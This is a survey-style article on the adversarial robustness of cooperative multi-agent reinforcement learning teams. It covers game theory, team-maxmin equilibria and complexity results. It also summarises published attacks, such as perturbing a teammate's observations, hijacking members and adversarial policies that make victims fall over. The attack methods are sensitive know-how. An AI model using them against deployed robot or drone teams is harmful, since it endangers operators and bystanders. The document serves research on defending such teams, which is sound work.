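# Adversarial robustness of cooperative learners in mixed cooperative-competitive multi-agent reinforcement learning

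## Teams, opponents and the games that mix them

In multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL), several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment, each from the rewards it receives. Cooperative learners train to maximise one reward shared by the whole team. They are typically used for warehouse robots, traffic signals along a road and drones in a swarm. The adversarial robustness of such a team is how much reward it keeps while something acts to lower that reward, such as a hijacked member or an outsider who tampers with what the members observe. Members are ordinarily trained on the assumption that they are all on the same side. When one of them is not, the others are in a mixed game, where some interests coincide and others conflict, but they are still using policies they learned for pure cooperation.

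### A single learner

In single-agent reinforcement learning, an agent repeatedly observes the state of its environment and chooses an action. After each action, the environment moves to a new state and returns a numerical reward. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions based on what it has observed. Its return is the sum of its rewards over time, with each later reward weighted less according to a discount factor, γ. A value function gives the expected return from each state under a given policy.

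Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, has an example small enough to work by hand. An agent moves along a corridor of three cells: left, middle and right. Each step succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the agent where it was. Entering the right-hand cell pays 1 and ends the matter, nothing else pays anything, and γ is 0.9. Suppose the policy is always to step right. From the middle cell the agent collects 1 with probability 0.8, and with probability 0.2 it is back where it started, one step later. So

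V(middle) = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.9 × V(middle),

which gives V(middle) = 0.8 / 0.82, or about 0.98. The left-hand cell is one step further from the reward and is worth about 0.86.

Learning algorithms more often use the value of an action in a state, written Q. From the middle of the corridor, stepping left once and then heading right is worth about 0.79, compared with 0.98 for stepping right at once, so an agent that knew these values would step right. At first, the agent knows neither the values nor that steps succeed four times in five. In Q-learning, it keeps an estimate of Q for every state and action. After each step, it moves the estimate for the state and action it just used towards the reward it received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. Policy gradient methods instead adjust the policy directly to raise the return. In problems larger than a corridor, neural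 networks represent the estimates and the policies.

### Several learners in one environment

The corridor problem is a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, probabilities of moving between states, a reward and a discount. A Markov game, which game theorists call a stochastic game, gives each agent its own set of actions and its own reward. The environment responds to the joint action, which is the combination of all the agents' simultaneous actions. The value of a state to agent i therefore depends on the policies of all the agents.

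Games are classified by their rewards. If all agents receive the same reward, the game is cooperative. If there are two players and one's reward is always the negative of the other's, the game is zero-sum. All other games are general-sum. In the prisoner's dilemma, the best-known general-sum game, two agents earn 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it earns 5 and the other earns 0. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) calls the three classes cooperative, competitive and mixed-motive. The usual solution concept for all of them is the Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that a discounted game with finitely many states and actions always has a Nash equilibrium and may have several.

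Each player's value depends on everyone's policy, so a return from a training run describes a group of policies rather than any single member of it. Garrido-Merchán illustrates this with a zero-sum game that alternates between two states. In the first, the players play matching pennies, and player one wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they do not. In the second, they play another small game that favours player one. One fixed pair of policies earns player one a return of 6.71 from the first state, but the value of the game, the most player one can guarantee against an opponent who replies as well as possible, is only 4.74. Player one exceeds that value because the opponent plays badly. A further calculation with the same equations shows that if player one keeps the same policy and the opponent switches to the best reply, the return drops to about −1.26. A policy can therefore score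 well with the partners and opponents it trained with and still score very badly against an opponent who has studied it.

In most team problems, each member has only a partial view of the environment, and the standard model is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP). *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2024) defines it as a set of agents, a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, transition probabilities that depend on the joint action, one reward function R(s, a) for the whole team, a set of possible observations for each agent with their probabilities, and a horizon or discount factor. The solution is a joint policy, made up of one local policy per agent that maps the agent's own history of observations and actions to its next action. In game theory, this model is a partially observable stochastic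 game in which all agents have the same reward, a condition that a hostile member breaks.

Even without opponents, these problems are very hard to solve exactly. An agent with two actions and two possible observations has 15 possible observation histories over four time steps, and so 2¹⁵ deterministic policies. A team of three such agents has 2⁴⁵ joint policies, or about 35 trillion. Finding the best joint policy of a finite-horizon Dec-POMDP is NEXP-complete, which Amato describes as essentially doubly exponential, whereas an ordinary Markov decision process can be solved in polynomial time. Practical methods therefore look for good policies rather than optimal ones.

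### How a team learns together

*A Survey of Progress on Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Open Environment* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists the difficulties that arise when each team member learns on its own. Each agent sees too little of the state to decide well. Its partners are also learning, so its environment keeps changing. And a single team reward doesn't show which agents earned it (the credit assignment problem).

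Together these can make a team fail even when its agents share the same goal. In a game that Garrido-Merchán analyses, two agents each pick one of three actions and receive the same payoff. If both pick the first they get 10, if both pick the second they get 6, and if both pick the third they get 4. If one picks the first and the other the second, they get −20, and all other combinations give 0. Early in training each agent picks roughly at random, so its partner gets an average of −3.33 from the first action, −4.67 from the second and 1.33 from the third. Both agents therefore learn to prefer the third action and get 4, whereas a single controller choosing for both would have found the 10 immediately.

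The common remedy is centralised training with decentralised execution. While the agents train, usually in a simulator, the learning algorithm may use anything it likes: the full state, every agent's observations, everyone's actions. Once deployed, each agent has only its own observations to go on. In actor-critic methods, which learn a policy and a value estimate side by side, this takes the form of

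a critic Q(s, a₁, …, aₙ) in training, and a policy πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ) for each agent in use,

where s is the state, aᵢ the action of agent i and hᵢ its own history. The critic is a network that judges joint actions, and the training procedure uses its judgements to correct the policies. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stresses that this is a design principle and not one algorithm. Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, traces the idea to work on planning and, before that, to the team decision theory of the 1950s, and remarks that to his knowledge nobody has ever defined it formally.

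A critic that takes all the agents' actions as input also deals with the way the environment shifts as other agents learn. Given the state and everyone's actions, the probabilities of the next state don't depend on the policies that chose those actions. Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017) made this argument for their algorithm MADDPG in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*. MADDPG gives each agent its own critic, so the agents' rewards may differ or even conflict.

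The critic is discarded after training, so the deployed system may have no component that observes the whole team and can readily detect when a member has started working against the others. The agents also learned about their partners only from partners that were cooperating.

Value decomposition is a form of centralised training aimed at credit assignment. It splits the team's estimated future reward into one part per agent. In the simplest version, the value decomposition network (VDN), the parts just add up:

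Q(h, a) ≈ Q₁(h₁, a₁) + Q₂(h₂, a₂) + … + Qₙ(hₙ, aₙ).

The algorithm adjusts all the parts together until their sum predicts the team's return. Each agent then keeps its own part and picks the action that scores highest on it. Because the total is a sum, the individually best actions always make up the best joint action, so the agents can choose separately. QMIX, a widely used successor, replaces the sum with a more flexible function that a network learns, and preserves this property by requiring that raising any agent's part never lowers the total.

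Some team values cannot be written as a sum of separate parts, one for each agent. Suppose two agents each choose between two actions, earning 1 if their choices match and 0 if they differ. In such a sum, the values of the two matching pairs must add up to the same total as those of the two mismatched pairs, because each total contains every part once. But the true totals here are 2 and 0. QMIX has the same limitation whenever one agent's best action depends on what another is doing at the same moment. Amato cautions that Qᵢ need not estimate any return that agent i can expect, and can be any number that makes the sum come out right.

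### Two kinds of mixed game

Researchers use the word "mixed" for two situations that have little in common beyond the name.

When a team faces an adversary, its members share the same interests, which are opposed to the adversary's. *Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) classifies contests between two teams as zero-sum, and a team against a single opponent is the smallest such contest. Every agent is clearly on one side or the other, even if the team members do not know who is on which side.

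Alternatively, each agent may have its own reward that partly overlaps with the others'. For example, two drivers merging into one lane both want to avoid a crash, but each would like to go first. There are no teams, and neither driver is trying to hurt the other. Social dilemmas, such as the prisoner's dilemma, are games of this kind. An agent in these games harms its partners only when doing so increases its own reward, so it makes sense to offer it more reward for cooperating. The same offer would not work on an adversary whose aim is to cause harm.

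A cooperative problem turns into a game against an adversary with one change. Take a Dec-POMDP with agents 1 to n and team reward R, and let an attacker take control of agent n. The states stay as they were, and so do the available actions, the transition probabilities and what each agent observes. Agents 1 to n−1 still receive R. Agent n now receives −R. The rewards are no longer equal, so the object is no longer a Dec-POMDP but a partially observable stochastic game between the remaining team and the adversary. What the team should be optimising changes from

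max over π₁, …, πₙ of E[return]  to  max over π₁, …, πₙ₋₁ of min over πₙ of E[return].

*Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) uses nearly the same setup. It divides the agents into adversaries and victims and gives each group its own shared reward, but the two rewards need not be exact negatives of each other. Choosing −R is pessimistic, because a hijacker who wants the drones for another purpose may do the team less damage than one who only wants it to fail.

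In this game, the team has a harder task than the adversary. A deployed team normally runs fixed policies, so to the adversary the teammates are part of the environment, with probabilities it can learn by trial and error. As Li and colleagues point out, this gives the adversary a single-agent reinforcement learning problem, and it can use any standard algorithm. The team must choose its policies beforehand, and they must hold up against every policy the adversary might learn. Hijacking a member is only one way to attack a team; other attacks work through observations or messages.

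### An example with three agents

A small game with three agents serves as a running example. Two agents are loyal to the team, and the third may be loyal or hostile. The team has two possible plans. The joint plan gives a reward of 10 if all three agents take part and 0 otherwise. The pair plan needs only the two loyal agents and gives a reward of 6 whatever the third does.

| | Third agent takes part | Third agent does not |
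|---|---|---|
| Joint plan | 10 | 0 |
| Pair plan | 6 | 6 |

### The usual test beds

Experiments often use two families of simulated tasks. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) introduced one of them, SMAC, which is built on the strategy game StarCraft II. Each unit in one army is a separate learning agent, and the game's hand-written script controls the opposing army. The 14 scenarios range from two units against a single fortification to 27 marines against 30. A unit sees to a distance of 9 but shoots only to a distance of 6, so it may have to move closer to an enemy it sees before it can fire. It cannot tell whether a teammate who is out of sight is dead. The full state of the map is available only during training. The agents share a reward for damage dealt, enemies killed and battles won, and researchers usually report the percentage of battles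 won. SMAC is a cooperative problem rather than a mixed game because the scripted enemy does not learn and so counts as part of the environment. It becomes mixed when an experimenter turns one of the allied units against its team.

In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) reported that algorithms had reached near-perfect scores on SMAC, and then trained policies that could see only the time step and their own identity number. These policies failed to learn anything good on only four of the maps. On several others they matched policies with full observations, because the scenarios start the same way every time and a memorised sequence of moves is enough to win. This is a concern for robustness results from SMAC, because if the agents barely look at one another, an experiment with a hijacked unit may mostly measure whether a fixed routine still works after losing one participant. SMACv2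 randomises the units and their starting positions to force the agents to react.

The multi-particle environments look much simpler. Lowe and colleagues placed a few agents and some landmarks on a plane, where the agents move and in some tasks send messages. Cooperative navigation is a pure team task in which the agents must cover all the landmarks without colliding. Most of the other tasks include an adversary. In predator-prey, several slow agents chase a faster one around obstacles. In keep-away, adversaries try to push a team off its target landmark, which the adversaries can identify only by watching where the team goes. In physical deception, a single adversary also tries to reach a target it cannot identify, so the team does best to spread out over all the landmarks and hide which one is the target. With two landmarks, agents that Lowe and colleagues trained with MADDPG did this about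 94% of the time. In covert communication, the conflict is over messages between two agents that share a secret key, while a third agent listens in.

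## Why mixed games are studied less than pure ones

MARL researchers often say that mixed games get less attention than purely cooperative or purely competitive ones. Their evidence varies, and little of it measures how much work has been done on mixed games.

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a 2019 overview of theory, calls the mixed setting "notoriously challenging and thus rather less well understood". This judgement is about theorems. The overview reports many convergence guarantees for cooperative teams and two-player zero-sum games, but the guarantees it reports for general-sum games hold only under strict assumptions or for games with special structure.

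In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) used keywords such as "chess" and "social dilemma" to sort multi-agent papers by the kind of game studied, then checked which kinds other papers cited. In machine learning and reinforcement learning papers, about 10–15% of citations to multi-agent work went to games of pure conflict, compared with 2% in economics and 4% in other multi-agent research. Reinforcement learning therefore leaned more towards pure conflict than those fields did, but these figures don't show whether mixed games are studied less than cooperative ones.

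Dafoe and colleagues also argue that mixed games are the normal case. If two players have two actions each and rank the four outcomes, there are 144 distinct games, and in the great majority the players share some interest. With a third player, pure conflict is very rare, because two of the three can usually gain by siding against the other. If they are right, mixed games would be under-studied even with an equal share of the papers. However, the proportion of mixed games among possible payoff tables may differ from the proportion among real problems.

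Later papers make narrower versions of the claim. *Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026) applies it to benchmarks, to motivate a new one. It lists the multi-particle environments as cooperative, although most of their tasks include an adversary. *Ad Hoc Teamwork in the Presence of Adversaries* (Fujimoto, Chatterjee and Ganguly, 2022) applies the claim to ad hoc teamwork, where agents must work with partners they have never met. It names one earlier study in that area that included an adversary, but gives no systematic count.

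Whether mixed games are studied less also depends on what counts as mixed. Yuan and colleagues treat a football match as the typical mixed game, because players cooperate within teams and compete between them. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* reserves the term for agents with individual rewards and discusses combinations of cooperating and competing agents under competition. The 2019 overview includes both kinds. The claim that mixed games are studied less is therefore well supported for theory, but only weakly supported for the amount of research.

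### How strong the reasons are

Researchers can rank algorithms for a cooperative team by one score, the team's return. In a mixed game, an agent's return depends on who else is playing, and researchers disagree about what to measure instead. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* explains that aiming for a Nash equilibrium assumes all agents reason perfectly about one another. Some researchers would rather find the best way to learn against a given class of opponents. Others measure regret, which is how much more an agent would have earned with the best fixed strategy in hindsight.

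Two-player zero-sum games also lack a single score that holds across all opponents, yet they produced the field's best-known successes, in chess, Go and poker. Researchers can instead use the most a player can guarantee against any opponent, and a team facing an adversary has such a guaranteed value too. The lack of a score is therefore a stronger reason for neglecting games where interests only partly overlap than for neglecting games between a team and an adversary, since a worst case over all opponents poorly describes partners who are not trying to do harm.

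Another reason is that mixed games can have many equilibria with different values. In a two-player zero-sum game, all equilibria have the same value, and the players can take their strategies from different equilibria and still be in equilibrium. Suppose instead that two drivers meet at a narrow bridge. In one equilibrium the first driver goes and the second waits, and in another they swap roles. Each driver prefers to be the one who goes, but if both go, they crash. Cooperative games can also have several equilibria, as in the earlier game with payoffs of 10, 6 and 4, but all the agents agree on which is best.

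Finding even one equilibrium of a general-sum game with two players and a single state is PPAD-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems in a class for which computer scientists know no fast general algorithm and expect none. This difficulty explains the shortage of theorems better than the shortage of experiments, because finding the best policy for a cooperative Dec-POMDP is also extremely hard, and researchers went ahead with approximate methods anyway.

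In both cooperative and mixed games, agents that learn at the same time keep changing the problem the others face. Lowe and colleagues add that policy gradient estimates get noisier as the number of agents grows. Centralised training lets theorists analyse a cooperative team much like a single learner, but it helps far less when the agents' goals conflict, because the central trainer has no single objective to optimise. Theorists can still offer a weaker guarantee for general-sum games with a single state. If every agent keeps its regret low, their average behaviour approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, a mediator draws a joint action, and no agent would do better by committing beforehand to an action of its own.

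Finally, part of the apparent gap comes from labelling, because benchmarks can present a contest between enemies as pure cooperation. SMAC, for example, counts as cooperative only because its enemy army is scripted. If learning agents replaced the script, the same maps and units would make a game between two teams. A team with a high win rate on SMAC can beat that script, but it might not beat an army that learns.

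### A team against one adversary

Theorists have closely studied one kind of mixed game, in which a team with a shared reward faces a single adversary whose reward is the negative of the team's. Von Stengel and Koller (1997) introduced the main solution concept for this game in *Team-Maxmin Equilibria*. Each team member picks a mixed strategy, which assigns a probability to each of its actions, and draws its action independently of its teammates. The team seeks the highest expected payoff it can secure against the adversary's best reply, which is the same max-min objective as for a team with a hijacked member.

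*Correlated vs. Uncorrelated Randomness in Adversarial Congestion Team Games* (2023) summarises the proof that any set of team strategies that maximises the payoff the team can guarantee against the adversary is part of a Nash equilibrium, and that no Nash equilibrium is better for the team. These team-maxmin equilibria all give the team the same payoff, so the team has a single target that doesn't depend on guessing what the adversary will do.

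Independent draws can lower a team's payoff. *Correlated strategies and team coordination* (Farina, 2021) works through a game in which two team members and an adversary each secretly turn a penny to heads or tails. The team earns 1 if all three pennies match and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the team members choose heads with probabilities p and q. The team's expected payoff is pq if the adversary chooses heads and (1−p)(1−q) if the adversary chooses tails. The adversary picks the side that gives the smaller payoff. Heads and tails are symmetric, so it is enough to consider cases where pq is the smaller, which means that p + q is at most 1. For any p, the best q is then 1−p, and the payoff is p(1−p). This is largest at p = 1/2, where the team gets 1/4.

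If both team members could follow one coin toss hidden from the adversary, their pennies would always match each other, and the adversary would match them half the time.

| How the two team members choose | Team's payoff against the adversary's best reply |
|---|---|
| Both always choose heads | 0 |
| Each tosses its own fair coin | 1/4 |
| Both follow one fair coin, hidden from the adversary | 1/2 |
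| Both follow one fair coin that the adversary can see | 0 |

The first row is also a Nash equilibrium. If the adversary always chooses tails, neither team member can improve on 0 by switching alone, because the other's penny still shows heads. *Team-maxmin equilibrium* (Basilico, Celli and colleagues, 2016) uses the same payoffs to show that a team can do arbitrarily worse in a bad equilibrium than in its best one. The example with the joint plan and the pair plan has a similar problem. Against a hostile third agent, the team-maxmin choice is the pair plan, worth 6. But if both loyal agents stick to the joint plan, they earn 0, and neither can carry out the pair plan alone.

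The team's value also depends on which side commits first. If the adversary had to commit first, its best strategy would be to flip a fair coin. The team could then agree on heads and win half the time, so its value would be 1/2 instead of 1/4. In a two-player zero-sum game, the two values would be equal by the minimax theorem. A deployed team with fixed policies has in effect committed first, so the lower value applies.

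Basilico and colleagues showed that in a game with n players, counting the adversary, and m actions each, a team that can coordinate its draws can earn up to mⁿ⁻² times as much as one that can't. For four team members and an adversary with ten actions each, that maximum is 1,000 times as much. The worst case is a larger version of the pennies game.

Losses were much smaller in randomly generated games. With two team members and one adversary, the average ratio settled at about 1.15 as the number of actions grew, and it stayed close to 1 even with four team members. When payoffs are random, the outcome rarely depends entirely on an exact match, so this average may not apply to tasks where teammates have to meet at one place without an enemy guessing which. In one structured class of games, modelled on price competition between firms, coordination seemed to matter more as the number of actions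 grew.

A team can coordinate its draws without sending messages during play. Farina describes a team that writes several joint plans in advance, puts each in an envelope and picks one at random just before the game. The members could also use a shared clock to seed identical random number generators. This looks easy for a team of learned policies, but it works only if the adversary doesn't know the seed. A hijacked member would normally know it, which puts the team in the last row of the table, where it does worse than if each member had randomized independently.

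### Computing an equilibrium

A team-maxmin equilibrium is a good target but hard to compute. Finding one is FNP-hard, so a fast general method would also solve a large family of search problems that experts consider intractable. Basilico and colleagues used a global optimisation program with a one-hour limit per game. With two team members and an adversary, it generally found exact solutions for up to 15 actions per player and approximate solutions for up to 130.

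An ordinary Nash equilibrium is easier to find. In *Algorithms and Complexity for Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Games*, Anagnostides, Kalogiannis and colleagues (2023) studied approximate equilibria, where no player can gain more than a small amount ε by changing its own strategy. They proved that finding one to high precision is complete for CLS (continuous local search), a class of problems that resemble following a smooth surface downhill until no small step helps. *The Complexity of Symmetric Equilibria in Min-Max Optimization and Team Zero-Sum Games* (2025) later showed that this holds with just two team members and one adversary. Theorists don't expect fast algorithms for the hardest problems in CLS, but the difficulty here is in reaching high precision. Anagnostides and colleagues also give a method that can find rough answers. Its running time grows as a power of 1/ε,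 so each further decimal place multiplies the time by a constant factor.

*Efficiently Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Markov Games* (Kalogiannis, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2022) extended this to games with many states. In each round of its algorithm, IPGmax, every team member independently adjusts its policy slightly in the direction that improves the team's return, and the adversary then switches to its best response. After enough rounds, a linear program computes the adversary's final policy.

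The pennies game shows why the last step is needed. When both team members toss fair coins, the adversary does equally well with heads or tails. But if it always played heads, each team member would gain by switching to heads, so this would not be an equilibrium. The linear program finds the mixture of heads and tails for the adversary at which neither team member gains by switching.

Kalogiannis and colleagues proved that the running time is polynomial in the number of states, 1/(1−γ), 1/ε and the sum of the agents' action counts. A method that treats the team as one player would have to handle every joint action. Ten team members with five actions each have almost 10 million joint actions, but only 50 actions in total. The proof also covers some teams whose members have different rewards, provided that a single function tracks how much each member gains by changing its own policy.

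The guarantee has limits that matter for learned teams. It assumes a finite set of states that every agent can see, whereas members of a Dec-POMDP see only part of the state. It also ensures only that the team reaches a Nash equilibrium, not necessarily the team's best one. In the pennies game, if both members start by always choosing heads, neither gains from a small change of its own, so the algorithm stays at 0. It would escape if it started slightly away from that point. The theorem therefore shows that a team can efficiently reach a point where no member can improve the result alone, but that result may be far below what the team could guarantee.

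The theory assumes identical rewards within the team because this simplifies the game. *Co-opetition Equilibrium in Adversarial Team Games with Heterogeneous Utilities* (2025) notes that such a team acts as a single player if it can coordinate its random draws, which makes the game an ordinary two-player contest. Teammates with different rewards may disagree about which joint strategy to use, and the paper proposes a separate equilibrium concept for them.

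### When both sides are teams

Adding adversaries does not necessarily make finding an equilibrium harder. *The Complexity of Two-Team Polymatrix Games with Independent Adversaries* (2024) considers games built from small contests between pairs of players, with several adversaries who don't interact with one another. Finding an approximate equilibrium in these games is in the complexity class CLS, as it is with one adversary.

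Games in which the adversaries also depend on each other are harder to analyse. *Towards convergence to Nash equilibria in two-team zero-sum games* (2021) proved that finding an equilibrium in a game between two teams is at least as hard as any problem in CLS. It also showed that several common gradient-based learning methods can fail to converge in such games, and proposed a method that converges under some conditions if it starts close enough to an equilibrium. Anagnostides and colleagues left the exact complexity open. *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* (2026) addresses this question and explains why earlier research had not settled it. A two-team game has only two objectives, which are directly opposed, so the hardness proofs for general-sum games don't apply. The efficient approximation methods described above have guarantees only for a single adversary.

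All this applies to adversaries that choose their actions separately. If one attacker controls two hijacked drones and picks both their actions together, the pair counts as one adversary with more actions, and the theory for a single adversary applies. This attacker is at least as dangerous as two separate ones because it can coordinate the drones' random choices, so computational hardness is a poor guide to how dangerous an attack is.

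Engineers built large systems despite the lack of guarantees. Dafoe and colleagues list capture the flag, the five-a-side battle game Dota 2, hide-and-seek and Honor of Kings as examples of progress on games between two teams. These are mixed games by Yuan and colleagues' definition, so researchers do train agents in such games. But the builders of the capture-the-flag and Dota 2 systems judged them mainly by how often they won. A win rate measures how well a loyal team plays against an opposing team, not how much of that performance would survive if one of the team's own members began to play for the enemy.

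Research on that question is more recent. The earliest attack on a cooperative team that Fujimoto and colleagues cite is by Lin and colleagues, from 2020. From 2021, they cite attacks on agents that learn by consensus and on the messages agents exchange, as well as a training method meant to make teams more resilient. Li and colleagues' work on hijacked minorities followed in 2023. These papers are too few to establish a trend, but they suggest that attacks on teams were becoming a separate research topic. Fujimoto and colleagues also pointed to a gap in how researchers evaluate such teams. An agent may need to treat a hostile partner differently from one that is merely unskilled, and a test has to define success for both cases.

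## What counts as an adversary in a team

An adversary can be a hijacked team member that earns −R whenever the team earns R, or an attacker that tampers with sensors, messages or training. A team that withstands one kind of adversary may fail against another, so researchers state a threat model, a set of assumptions about the adversary. In *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Jiang and Kong (2026) divide theirs into what the adversary knows, can do and wants. A full threat model also needs to include when the adversary acts, because some attacks take place while the team is still learning.

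### What the adversary controls

An adversary can alter agents' observations without changing their policies. Agent i receives oᵢ + δᵢ instead of its true observation oᵢ, so its policy picks an action for a situation the agent isn't in. Researchers usually limit the size of δᵢ to a small budget ε so that the change could pass for a sensor error.

With forced actions, the agent observes correctly and plans a normal action, but the adversary replaces it before it takes effect. *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* (2026) considers a hidden coalition of team members that sees the whole team's planned actions and can then change its own. The learning algorithm receives the planned actions, the reward and the next state, but not which members changed their actions or what they did instead. Filtering out suspicious messages doesn't help, because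 the harm comes from the executed actions.

A hijacked member follows a policy trained by the adversary, as in Li and colleagues' work on adversarial minorities. Teammates may be unable to tell this from forced actions, since they see the same behaviour in both cases. With forced actions, though, the original policy is still running, so anyone with access to the actions it selected could compare them with what the agent did.

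An adversary can also send false messages. It can move normally but send mᵢ + δᵢ instead of its usual message mᵢ, and teammates that rely on the message then choose worse actions.

An outsider controls none of the team's members, sensors or messages. It can affect the team only through ordinary actions in the shared environment, such as choosing where to stand or drive. It may be an opponent with a stake in the outcome or a bystander that belongs to neither side.

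| Attack | What the adversary changes | What stays normal |
|---|---|---|
| Altered observations | What a member observes | Every member's policy |
| Forced actions | The action a member carries out | That member's observations and plans |
| Hijacked member | A member's whole policy | The other members' policies |
| False messages | What a member tells the others | That member's own movements |
| Outsider | Only its own actions | Everything inside the team |

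An adversary that chooses an agent's actions can reproduce anything the agent would do on altered observations, so control over actions is at least as dangerous as control over observations. An adversary that can only alter observations may be unable to cause the most harmful action, because the agent's policy might not choose that action for any observation within ε of the true one. A team that performs well when one member's observations are slightly wrong may therefore still fail when an adversary controls that member's actions.

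### What it knows and when it acts

An adversary with white-box access knows the policy network's weights and can calculate which small change to an observation makes the policy least likely to take the right action. An adversary with black-box access does not know the weights, so it usually trains a substitute policy, either in the original training environment or by imitating recorded observation-action pairs. Changes that work against the substitute often work against the real policy too.

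In *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2025) asked whether an adversary that knows too little to build a substitute can still do harm. In one of their attacks, the adversary can read and alter the agents' observations but cannot see their actions. It trains a network to predict each agent's observation from those of the others, then searches for small changes to the observations that make the predictions as wrong as possible. StarCraft units, for example, often win by all shooting at the weakest enemy, and the attack can make each unit see a different enemy as the weakest. As few as 1,000 time steps of observations could be enough to train the network. On several of the 22 tasks tested, this attack did at least as well as one based on imitation.

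In Andam and colleagues' other attack, the adversary cannot even read the observations. It adds fixed changes that push different agents' observations in perpendicular directions, as someone might spoof a GPS signal without knowing the receiver's true position. Keeping a team's policies secret is therefore weak protection. However, both attacks require write access to the agents' observations, and Andam and colleagues do not explain how an adversary would get it.

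An adversary can also act earlier and corrupt the learning itself. In reward poisoning, it changes the reward before the learner receives it. In action poisoning, it changes the action before the environment receives it. *Efficient Adversarial Attacks on Online Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Lai, 2023) studies both attacks on several learners and cites other work in which the attacker controls one of the learners. Damage from corrupted learning remains in the policies after the adversary has gone, whereas a trained team whose observations are attacked still has its original policies when the attack stops, though it may already have lost units or time.

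### Adversarial policies in a two-player game

Researchers already knew that small changes to an image could make a learned policy fail. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Adversarial Policies* that an attacker usually can't edit what another agent sees. A pedestrian can't add noise to a car's camera image but can step into view. Gleave and colleagues asked whether an agent could make another agent fail through ordinary actions alone.

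Gleave and colleagues tested this on games between two simulated robots, using policies that other researchers had trained for 680 to 1,360 million time steps against older versions of their opponents. In one game, a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. They froze the runner's policy and trained a new blocker against it with a standard algorithm, rewarding it for winning. The blocker could play against the runner any number of times but had no access to the runner's network. Its training took 20 million time steps, less than 3% as many as the runner's.

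The new blocker learned to drop to the ground and lie in contorted positions, and the runner fell over without being touched. This adversary won 86% of its games, compared with 47% for a normal blocker.

To find out why, Gleave and colleagues masked the runner by replacing the part of its observation that described the blocker's body with a fixed value typical of the start of a game. The masked runner did worse against the normal blocker, which won 78% of games instead of 47%, but it won 99% of games against the adversary. The adversary used the same policy against the masked and unmasked runners, so the unmasked runner must have failed because of what it saw and not because the adversary was in its way.

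Unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain the result either, because blockers that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of games. The evidence is less clear for a second game, a penalty shoot-out, where random and limp opponents won as often as 30–50% of the time.

The attack was weaker when the adversary had less freedom. In a sumo game where a fallen player loses, the adversary learned to kneel in the centre. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it, but against two others the adversary won only 62% and 45% of games, fewer than normal opponents won. It also did much worse when four-legged robots replaced the humanoids. Gleave and colleagues attribute this to the adversary having fewer joint positions with which to influence what the victim saw.

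Training the runner further against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate in the running game from 87% to about 10%. But a new adversary, trained against the retrained runner, won at least as often as the first had. It won by lying down and tripping the runner, so the extra training may have removed the original confusion without making the runner safe. The runner also lost its ability to play against the normal blocker. Training against both opponents reduced this problem, but the normal blocker still won 57% of games, up from 48% before the extra training.

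Gleave and colleagues chose zero-sum games because even the best policy in a cooperative task may be exploitable. In the example with two plans, two agents with a loyal partner should choose the joint plan, but if the partner turns hostile they get 0 instead of 10. Their policy was right for the task they trained on. A large loss after an attack on a teammate therefore doesn't show that the others learned badly, because they may have depended on that teammate's help.

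### One member with altered observations

In *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues (2020) presented what they believed was the first robustness analysis of a cooperative team. They trained the team with QMIX on a SMAC map with two Stalkers and three Zealots on each side. The adversary could alter one allied Stalker's observations.

The attack has two steps:

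1. The adversary learns which action by the Stalker would hurt the team most. It uses reinforcement learning to find a policy for the Stalker that minimises the team's reward.
2. At each time step, it searches for a small change to the Stalker's observation that makes the Stalker's own policy choose that action.

The adversary needs the first step because QMIX learned to estimate the team's reward only from agents that chose their highest-valued actions, so its estimate is unreliable when a member misbehaves. The first step requires only the ability to run the team and its environment. The second, as Lin and colleagues carried it out, also requires the Stalker's network weights. They changed two features of the observation at a time, because changing one tended to raise or lower the values of all the actions together. In the first step, they also penalised the adversary for choosing actions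 that the Stalker's network valued far below its top action, because these were hard to induce.

The full attack reduced the team's average reward from 20 to 9.4 and its win rate from 98.9% to 0%. The observation has 96 features, each between −1 and 1, and the changes to them added up to 8.3 on average. The Stalker walked away from its team at the start, hid until the others were nearly defeated, and then approached the enemy and usually died.

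Lin and colleagues also controlled the Stalker's actions directly, which can show how much of the damage required a clever adversary. Without an attack, the team won 99.8% of its games.

| How the Stalker's actions are chosen | Average team reward | Games won |
|---|---|---|
| By its own policy | 20.00 | 99.8% |
| At random | 11.10 | 3.4% |
| The action its own network rates lowest | 10.52 | 1.0% |
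| By the learned adversarial policy | 9.39 | 0% |

When the Stalker merely acted at random, the team's reward fell by 8.9 points, about 84% of the loss under the learned adversarial policy. So most of the damage came from losing one useful fighter out of five in an even battle. The experiment shows that this team couldn't make up for the loss of the Stalker's help, but it is weaker evidence that the Stalker misled its teammates. It also covers only one map, one learning algorithm and one attacked unit.

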